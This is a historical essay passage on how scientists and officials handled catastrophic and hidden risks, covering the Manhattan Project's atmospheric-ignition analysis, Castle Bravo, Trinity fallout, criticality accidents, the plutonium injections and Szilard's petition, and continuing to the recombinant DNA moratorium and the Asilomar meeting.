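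The safety factor is the ratio of energy losses to energy gains. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at relatively low temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature slightly above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

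A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, which makes ignition harder than the margin of 1.6 alone suggests. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 meters through air, so a smaller fireball would lose many of its alpha particles before they could heat it. A sphere of that radius contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone would need about 6 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore have to fission more than 1,000 metric tons, even if all its energy went into the air. Trinity fissioned about one kilogram. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air this way, which raises the requirement to more than 100,000 metric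 tons.

They also argued that the reaction should stop within a few hundred meters even if the fireball somehow grew large. In a big mass of hot air, X-rays hit electrons on the way out and take energy from them, which cools the air faster. This process is called inverse Compton scattering.

The three physicists still could not exclude some "less simple mode of burning," and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly to measure these reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the physicists had assumed in their report. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for.

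Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, studied the question more thoroughly in 1979 and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the sea. The sea could burn only if it had about twenty times as much deuterium as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

### What they knew before Trinity

The three physicists wrote LA-602 in 1946, but the work behind it had begun four years earlier. Bethe's and Teller's testimony supports this, and later documents refer to an unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller wrote on the subject in 1943. LA-602 is dated thirteen months after the Trinity test, which may be why Matheny, in his remark for CSET, thought that the calculations were done only after the test.

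A letter from Teller to Fermi, dated October 31, 1945, is better evidence than anyone's memory. Teller assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test, in July 1945, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts." They had therefore reached conclusions before the test, though Teller considered them somewhat less secure than the later ones. But he was promoting the hydrogen bomb, which would look safer if the earlier risk seemed larger.

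It remains unclear how much of LA-602's argument existed by the day of the test. Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition impossible. That conclusion seems too strong if the wartime estimates, like LA-602, replaced the missing measurement with a value that was certainly too high, but the surviving evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

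### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk first appeared in print in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million," and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's summary of her article changes three in one million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

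In 1976 Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. AI Impacts sides with Buck, because Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed her account. But Ball points out that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview really took place.

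Compton's silence is weak evidence, since people often let a magazine's mistakes stand. The calculation also gives reason to doubt Buck, because it produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which cannot be converted into a probability such as three in a million. That figure could only express how much someone trusted the argument. Physicists on the project may have talked that way, since Teller told Web of Stories that later work improved "our assurance of one in a million" to none at all. Compton could have said something similar to Buck, but the evidence does not support citing three in a million as the limit that governed the test.

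Bethe and Buck may also have been answering different questions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the risk that a safety argument gives from the risk that remains because the argument may be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it does. Bethe's conclusion that ignition was "impossible" makes the first term zero but does not change the second. Suppose that an argument that looks solid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Trinity, but they give a total risk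 of one in a million, however confident the physicists are.

Bethe said that Fermi was trying to relieve the tension at the test when he offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. In another version, the bet was on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes that physicists already knew ignition was impossible when he made the joke.

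Matheny repeated a claim that Fermi had put the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere as high as 10 percent. Bethe's recollection contradicts this claim, which may be a garbled memory of Fermi telling Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium had a 10 percent chance.

Bethe's only worry at Trinity was that a part he had helped design would fail. But James Conant, a chemist who helped Bush oversee the project, was startled by how long the flash lasted and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

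### What a small group could and could not do

Teller's worry quickly reached someone with authority. It had to pass through only one other person, Oppenheimer, and it went up the hierarchy before anyone knew whether it was sound. Nobody else in the United States could explode a bomb while the physicists were still calculating, so they had no domestic rival like the one Joliot's team had in Columbia. They also had three years to check the danger, because the plants did not produce enough explosive until 1945. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay that applies the episode to AI, calls it an "admirable account of security and care" during a wartime race.

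But the physicists, who had raised the question with their superiors, failed to convince them of the answer. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and that the danger continued to trouble Compton. Officials also kept asking about it, which the physicists found tiresome. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the worry "somehow got into a document that went to Washington," where someone would notice it every so often and send the question back down.

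No outsider checked the work before the test. Ord objects that everyone who judged the risk worked on the project to build the bomb, and that a handful of scientists from one country decided for the whole world. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and a second to analyze the problem from scratch. Secrecy did not rule this out, because the project had thousands of scientists, and a British group that included the able theorist Rudolf Peierls had joined them at Los Alamos.

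In 1946, when the Navy and Army were preparing an underwater test, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the water. Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he said that the case for running even a slight risk of so enormous a disaster looked very weak to an outsider, and he feared that the public would turn against science if it found out. The letter reached Groves and may have prompted LA-602, which appeared five months later, though nobody has shown that it did.

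Bridgman was asking how small a risk has to be before anyone may take it. Buck's three in a million is the only numerical limit on record. AI Impacts calculates that, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, this limit equals 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. In 2000, during a dispute over a particle collider, the physicist Adrian Kent argued that experts with no stake in an experiment should help set such limits well before it takes place. He proposed a limit of one chance in a quadrillion per year, billions of times stricter than Buck's.

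If the Americans had refused to go ahead, Germany could still have built a bomb. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could also have destroyed the world. In that case the Americans would have had good reason to tell their enemies what they had found.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb from Los Alamos exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of about 5 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15, about 750 times as much as Trinity.

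The mistake was to treat one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel as inert. The designers counted on lithium-6, which made up 40 percent of the lithium, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, which also made tritium, and according to Ord it contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

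*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts might handle experiments that could end the world, describes scientists trapped in their bunkers and ships outside the calculated danger zone caught by the blast. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

Ord thinks the error casts doubt on the wartime calculation, because Los Alamos had spent longer on Bravo and knew more about fusion by then, yet still got the answer badly wrong. He thinks people should demand less than a 1 percent chance of a major error before they risk humanity on a calculation, and doubts that the physicists of 1945 could have promised that. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that a model can leave something out even when the theory is right and the arithmetic is correct, as the Bravo model left out lithium-7.

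Bravo is a fair warning about secret calculations, but it is weaker evidence against this one. Bravo's designers needed an accurate prediction, and they went wrong by assuming that a nucleus would not react. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit, and they assumed that every nitrogen nucleus would react as readily as its size allowed. Heating a 57-meter sphere of air to the dangerous temperature would also take more than 20,000 megatons, over 1,000 times all the energy Bravo released. Without that energy requirement, the comparison would be frightening, because their smallest safety factor was 1.6 and Los Alamos's prediction for Bravo was off by a factor of three.

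### Was the question simply easy?

The objection that physics made the test safe, no matter who controlled it, has a lot of truth to it. In 1938 Teller and George Gamow worked out how fast nuclei fuse inside stars, and LA-602 applied the same method to air. The one quantity nobody had measured had an obvious upper limit, since two nuclei can't react much more often than they touch.

In Germany, however, known physics did not guarantee a clear answer. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty or might go on indefinitely. Heisenberg gave him no final answer, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might be turned into a glowing star. Speer was writing decades later, and Ball says that Germany gave up on a bomb for other reasons, chiefly that it could not finish one in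 time. Still, Heisenberg's group was also small and expert, and it left the minister in charge unsure about a question that physicists could have settled. At Los Alamos, too, the designers of Bravo could have arranged to measure what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, but they did not think it mattered.

So the physics made an answer possible, and the Berkeley group deserves credit for asking early and checking. Its small size would have mattered much more if Bethe had found that the air might burn. Groves and his superiors would then have had to give up a weapon they believed Germany was building, on the advice of a few theorists whose calculations they could not check themselves. Because Bethe found that the air would not burn, nobody learned whether they would have used their power to stop the project.

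## How secrecy affected other hazards and objections in the Manhattan Project

Igniting the atmosphere would have killed Compton, Oppenheimer and Groves along with everyone else, but most of the project's other dangers fell on people further from the decisions, such as plant workers, ranchers in New Mexico, hospital patients, and the inhabitants of Japanese cities. The same few officials controlled these risks and had the money and authority to deal with a danger once they knew about it. But their secrecy kept many people from learning they were in danger and kept others from objecting.

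### Oak Ridge and the green water

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope, from ordinary uranium. The Army restricted knowledge of the bomb's physics to Los Alamos, so managers at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked. Most of their workers did not know they were separating uranium. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, describes how this secrecy nearly led to a disaster.

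The staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium-235 they had, so Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to help. The Army objected but let him go. At the plant he saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and when they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

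The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so well under a tenth of that amount can sustain a chain reaction when dissolved in water. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, although the uranium would not explode like a bomb.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much uranium could safely sit together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The danger was easy to fix by keeping the boxes apart and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining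 the physics. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman answered that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the reasons. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plants. Oak Ridge's production plants had no accidental chain reaction until 1958.

Feynman told this as a funny story some thirty years later and probably improved the dialogue, but the underlying problem is clear. The physicists who understood slow neutrons had not seen the plant, where the staff had never heard of them. Segrè discovered the danger only because he had come to the plant for another reason.

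Once Los Alamos knew of the danger, the hierarchy worked very well. One officer could change the policy in minutes, and nobody had to argue about the cost of a redesign. It helped that an accident would have threatened the bomb's uranium supply as well as the workers.

Compartmentalization also slowed the work. Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and the group had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months.

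### Daghlian and Slotin

Scientists at Los Alamos understood criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, but two of them still died in criticality accidents.

On August 21, 1945, a week after President Truman announced Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. Only a guard was with him. As he was about to add another brick, his counters showed that it would make the core supercritical. He drew the brick back, but it slipped and fell onto the core. He pushed it off and took the stack apart. He died 28 days later. The laboratory then forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone.

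Nine months later, on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin used the same core with seven other people in the room. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) includes a report that Raemer Schreiber, who was present, wrote a week afterward. A colleague, Alvin Graves, had asked for a demonstration, and Slotin said he could do one "in about two minutes." He lowered a beryllium shell over the plutonium with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell dropped. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin flipped the shell off. Slotin had received about 2,100 rem, four times Daghlian's dose, and died nine days later. The others received between 37 and 360 rem.

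Schreiber did not want anyone to blame Slotin. He wrote that most of those present knew enough to protest, but none of them had. He doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, since Slotin had nominally followed the old ones. He suggested moving people to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous about the work, and sending every plan for a new assembly to several people, any of whom could veto it. Malenfant, a Los Alamos scientist looking back after fifty years, judged management negligent in both accidents. After the second, the laboratory's deputy director stopped all assembly by hand until there was a building where scientists could do the work by remote control.

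Neither secrecy nor wartime haste explains Slotin's death, because the people in the room had the relevant knowledge and the war had been over for months. They were a small group of experts who trusted one another, and Schreiber says their confidence in Slotin was one reason nobody took the danger seriously. The Berkeley theorists of 1942 had quickly examined a strange new danger, but expertise protected people less from a danger they worked with every week.

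### A reactor in the middle of Chicago

On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, contained 330 metric tons of graphite and about 46 metric tons of uranium and uranium oxide. It had no containment building, and more than three million people lived in the city around it.

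Groves had ordered a building for the experiment outside Chicago, but construction fell behind. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, Compton avoided asking the university's president for permission to run it on campus instead. He later explained that the president would have had to refuse, which would have been the wrong answer. Conant is said to have turned white when he heard about it.

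Fermi had good reason to expect that he could control the pile. Less than 1 percent of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds or more after the rest. These delayed neutrons, which Szilard had dismissed as a side effect in 1939, make a reactor controllable. As long as the reaction cannot grow without them, it grows slowly enough for people to stop it. In Fermi's pile each fission led, on average, to 1.0006 more, while the dangerous level was about 1.0065. He announced in advance which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb continuously. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, and then he shut the pile down.

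If Anyone Builds It credits Fermi's understanding with keeping Chicago safe and says that inspectors without it would have been of little use. That is fair, and as the site notes, Fermi could still have been surprised, as Castle Bravo's designers were. His skill doesn't justify Compton's decision to bypass the university's president, however. Compton had been willing to give up the bomb rather than risk igniting the atmosphere, but when the risk was smaller and limited to one city, he kept the question from the president, the person most likely to refuse.

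### Fallout from Trinity

In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion, could spread well beyond the Trinity test site. The project sent out monitors to follow the cloud and kept about 150 soldiers with vehicles ready to evacuate people if the readings got too high.

The Army evacuated nobody for the Trinity test and told none of the people in the four surrounding counties about it beforehand. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* (Couig, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at about 37,500, including a family 12 miles from the bomb. Afterward the nearby air base announced that an ammunition magazine had exploded, with "no loss of life or limb to anyone," and children played in falling ash that they thought was snow.

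Project officials knew within days that the danger had been serious. On July 21 the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, reported to Groves that the dust had been a potential hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test be held at a site with no one living within 150 miles.

In 2010, after years of searching the Los Alamos archives, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that radiation in public areas had reached 10,000 times the level now allowed. Most of the residents kept dairy cows and drank rainwater off their roofs, so they swallowed fallout in addition to being exposed to it from outside the body. No estimate of their doses had yet included the fallout they swallowed.

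In a summary quoted in NukeWatch's *NCI Virtual Briefing on results from the Study to Estimate Radiation Doses*, the National Cancer Institute later attributed "perhaps several hundred cancers" to the Trinity test, mainly of the thyroid and mostly among people who lived in five New Mexico counties in 1945. The uncertainty is large, with estimates for thyroid cancer alone ranging from 80 to 530 extra cases by 2034.

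The fallout also went much farther than New Mexico. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined a model of how particles travel with hourly reconstructions of the weather in July 1945 and found that fallout reached 46 states within ten days. When they varied the weather data within its likely errors, the count was always 45 or 46. Most of those states received very little fallout, and the results do not show how many people became ill.

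Before the test, secrecy was a real reason to say nothing, because warning 37,500 people would have revealed that something major was about to happen in the desert. That reason was much weaker by mid-August, when the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and published Smyth's account of the project. Couig and colleagues fault the government most for this later silence. It could have told residents about the fallout on their land, and begun studying their health, decades sooner than it did.

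Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 for uranium workers and people harmed by nuclear tests, but left out those who had lived downwind of Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024. In 2025, eighty years after the Trinity test, Congress revived it and extended it to cover tests from 1945 onward. A documentary about the New Mexico families probably helped bring about this change, according to Kamerick (2026) in *'First We Bombed New Mexico' tells the story of Trinity Test downwinders*. Eligible New Mexicans can now receive $100,000, and Sisk (2026), in *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families*, reports that swindlers are already trying to take the money. On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived law. It had approved over 14,000 of some 67,000 claims, which came from across the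 country and included those of uranium workers.

The government announced many of its Nevada tests in the 1950s, and people downwind were still exposed to fallout, so secrecy was not the only cause. But those people knew what had happened, and Congress compensated them 35 years before it compensated the people near Trinity.

### The plutonium injections

The project took its workers' health seriously and had a health group unlike anything in most factories of the 1940s. In a passage that Couig and colleagues quote, Smyth described the group's three tasks: detecting exposure with instruments and clinical tests, studying how radiation affects people, and planning the plants' shielding.

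The same concern for workers led to the project's worst treatment of outsiders. To set a safe limit for people who handled plutonium, doctors wanted to know how much of it the body retains and excretes. Between April 1945 and July 1947 they injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who had been hospitalized after a car accident.

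In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton found that the doctors who ran the plutonium experiments had not expected the patients to benefit and, with one exception, had probably not told the patients they were part of an experiment. During the war even the word "plutonium" was secret. By 1947 officials were using secrecy to protect themselves. That year the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army in January, ordered its staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published the names of five of the patients.

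### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the reason many of the scientists had joined the project. Some scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, who had finished most of their own work, began to ask whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan.

That spring Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to Truman. Szilard also served on a committee led by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, which recommended in June that the United States first demonstrate the bomb where it would kill nobody. The Franck Report also argued that secrecy could not preserve the American lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would make it harder to agree on controlling the weapon afterward.

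Franck took the report to Washington and left it with an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb, and Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton made up its scientific panel. The panel rejected a demonstration, writing, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

The Franck Report therefore got an answer, though not from anyone independent, but Szilard's next attempt, a petition to Truman, got none. The final version, dated July 17, asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms and Japan had refused to surrender. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that between 65 and 150 people signed one draft or another.

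Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. Groves held on to it until August. By then the July 25 order to bomb Japan had gone out. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Secrecy also limited who could sign Szilard's petition, because workers who did not know they were building a bomb could not form an opinion on its use. The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the Army stopped it, saying it implied that the project had a working weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Oppenheimer was himself advising the government on how to use the bomb, and Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened to him. After the war,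 Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers continued to work on weapons.

Truman would probably have used the bomb even if he had read the petition. His advisers had already considered a demonstration, and the chemist Lilli Hornig, who heard about the petition at Los Alamos, thought the military had decided long before. But Groves, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, denied the signers a hearing.

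### Which dangers got attention

The project's leaders responded best to hazards that threatened the bomb project or everyone. Teller's question about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere reached Compton within days, and the Army took only five minutes to decide that staff at Oak Ridge could be taught the physics they needed to work safely. The leaders did much less for people who had no say in the project and whose injuries would not delay it.

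How much each response demanded of the project might explain this as well as secrecy does. Moving boxes apart demanded far less than giving up a weapon would have. The ignition question, as it turned out, took only some theorists' time. Trinity is the best case for telling the two explanations apart, because after the war a truthful notice to the ranchers would have taken almost no effort or money. The government still did not send one, and officials found it easy to stay silent because the ranchers did not know enough to complain.

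### How long the secret lasted

Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, worked in the theoretical division and was authorized to know how the plutonium bomb worked. He described it to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before the Trinity test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, passed on information separately. Feynman, a friend of Fuchs, borrowed Fuchs's car to go to his dying wife and learned only later that Fuchs had been using it to deliver secrets.

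Feynman had been complaining about security for years. At first, scientists kept their papers in wooden cabinets that anyone could empty from below, and workmen cut a hole in the fence as a shortcut. Shortly after the war, Feynman opened nine cabinets containing copies of the laboratory's secret documents. Their owner had used the same combination for all nine, 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant *e*.

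Los Alamos let its scientists talk to one another because they could not have designed a bomb otherwise. A spy among them, such as Klaus Fuchs, could therefore learn nearly everything, and better locks would not have stopped him. Compartmentalization was strictest for the workers at Oak Ridge, even though they had fewer secrets to reveal and knowing about neutrons would have done more to keep them safe.

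The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on August 29, 1949. Historians often estimate that the spies saved it a year or two. It had capable physicists, and for some time its main difficulty was finding enough uranium. The Franck Report's forecast of a "few years" had been good. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

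The Soviet government did not announce the test. An American plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later, and Truman told the public in September. Kodak had found out about Trinity in much the same way, from fallout that contaminated the cardboard it used to pack film. Couig and colleagues report that a company official worked out that a nuclear explosion was the cause and kept it to himself until 1949.

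## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar meeting, 1971 to 1975

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s had nobody like Groves above them. They worked in universities and institutes in many countries, published their results, and shared viruses and enzymes. If some decided an experiment was too dangerous, they could do little more than ask the others not to do it.

### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

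The experiment that Paul Berg shelved involved SV40, a monkey virus. Researchers discovered it in 1960 in the monkey kidney cells manufacturers used to grow polio vaccine, and soon found that it caused tumors in hamsters. Some batches of the vaccine had contained it. By 1973 several million people who had received the vaccine showed no sign of extra cancers, but nobody had studied them thoroughly.

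Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry genes into mammalian cells and see how the genes worked there. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, proposed putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*, which would copy them every time it divided. A single *E. coli* can become 100 billion in a day. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, so a strain carrying tumor genes might spread.

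In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on June 28. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, after the Asilomar meeting, describes the call in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* (1991). Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 made human cells in culture look like tumor cells, and urged him not to use "a bug that grows in your gut." Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition." In the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), which includes recordings from Asilomar, Mertz recalls Berg asking who "this kook" was.

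Berg then asked colleagues and friends what they thought, and could not convince himself there was no risk. He said he would have taken the chance if he had been the only one exposed, but he doubted he had the right to decide for the people around him. That fall he put the experiment on hold and asked Pollack to help organize a conference on tumor viruses.

About 100 scientists attended that conference, also at Asilomar, in January 1973. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans. Francis Black of Yale argued that the lives cancer research could save might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now directed Cold Spring Harbor, replied that those who died might be people who had no part in the research or its fame.

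### How joining DNA became easy

Berg's original method of joining DNA needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought that probably no other laboratory had them all. In 1972 a student of Herbert Boyer's in San Francisco isolated another enzyme, EcoRI, which cuts DNA at one particular short sequence. Mertz discovered that the cut ends stick together, because EcoRI cuts the two strands at slightly different points and leaves a short single-stranded tail on each end. The tails match one another even when the DNA comes from different species. A researcher could cut two kinds of DNA with EcoRI, mix them, let the tails pair up, and seal the joints with a second enzyme, a procedure Mertz thought a bright high school student could do.

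Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, supplied a way to copy the result. He studied plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome and that often carry genes for antibiotic resistance. In the fall of 1972, he and Boyer met at a Honolulu delicatessen and planned a joint experiment, making notes on napkins. They used EcoRI to join two plasmids that gave resistance to different antibiotics, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which copied it. Soon afterward, they and their colleagues joined frog DNA to a plasmid, and *E. coli* copied that too.

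Other laboratories quickly obtained EcoRI, but Cohen said that his plasmid was at first the only one known to work, so for a while he controlled something that others needed. He and Berg received a stream of requests, and Berg found that some callers had never thought about whether their experiments were safe. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some wanted to do much the same tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg said he was "really shocked."

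### The Singer and Söll letter

In June 1973 Boyer described the plasmid experiment at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. That afternoon two young researchers, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the organizers, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the last of the conference, the participants who were still there discussed the hazards for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee.

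In a draft of their letter to the Academy's president, Singer and Söll (1973) warned that scientists might create new viruses "of unpredictable nature" and that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* published the final version in September. The Academy asked Berg to take charge, as Singer had suggested.

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. They started planning a conference for the following February, but realized that other scientists might do some of the most worrying experiments before then. Attempts to put herpes virus DNA into a plasmid were imminent. Berg recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

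### The Berg letter

The result was the letter of July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Its signers asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This also covered new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics.
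- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signers asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans involving other animal DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses. They asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

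Seven of the Berg letter's eleven signers had been at the MIT meeting. The other four were Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose laboratories had done much of the work described in the letter. Unlike Szilard's private appeal to Joliot, the letter had the Academy's endorsement, and *Science* and *Nature* both printed it.

Everyone complied. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum proposing stricter limits. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, objected. *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research, and he wrote back that he wished the statement had been "presented less pompously."

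The signers asked for a halt to only two types of experiment. According to Grace, they kept the list short partly to make it easier to accept. The Science History Institute's podcast overstates the halt when it says that everyone at Asilomar refrained from recombinant DNA research for eight months.

### Who was at the meeting

Berg organized the February 1975 meeting with David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, Richard Roblin of Harvard, and Singer. Berg asked for suggestions but chose the final list of guests himself. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, people chosen by the leaders of the scientific sessions, and experts on the hazards. They count 155 participants, including 51 from outside the United States and 21 from the press.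 Fredrickson lists only 16 journalists.

A few participants came from companies, including Merck, General Electric and the British branch of the American drug firm Searle. Five participants came from the Soviet Union. The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting and also funded much of the research.

Pollack declined his invitation and suggested Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who had publicly warned about the misuse of genetics. Beckwith stayed away because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether.

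### Three days of argument

Baltimore told the participants on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They then spent much of their time on technical talks. Alexander Capron, a law professor, eavesdropped at the queue for the only payphone and heard scientists telling colleagues at home about experiments they could start as soon as they got back.

On the second day, a working group on plasmids presented a long, cautious set of rules. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the recommendations would turn into law. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months, but the podcast's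 producers found no answer from him on the tapes.

Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard. He also led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria and DNA carriers that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Until then the discussion had mostly been about physical barriers such as sealed rooms and filters. One group of scientists stayed up that night and designed a safer virus for carrying DNA. Cohen was skeptical and compared waiting for safe carriers to waiting for the Messiah.

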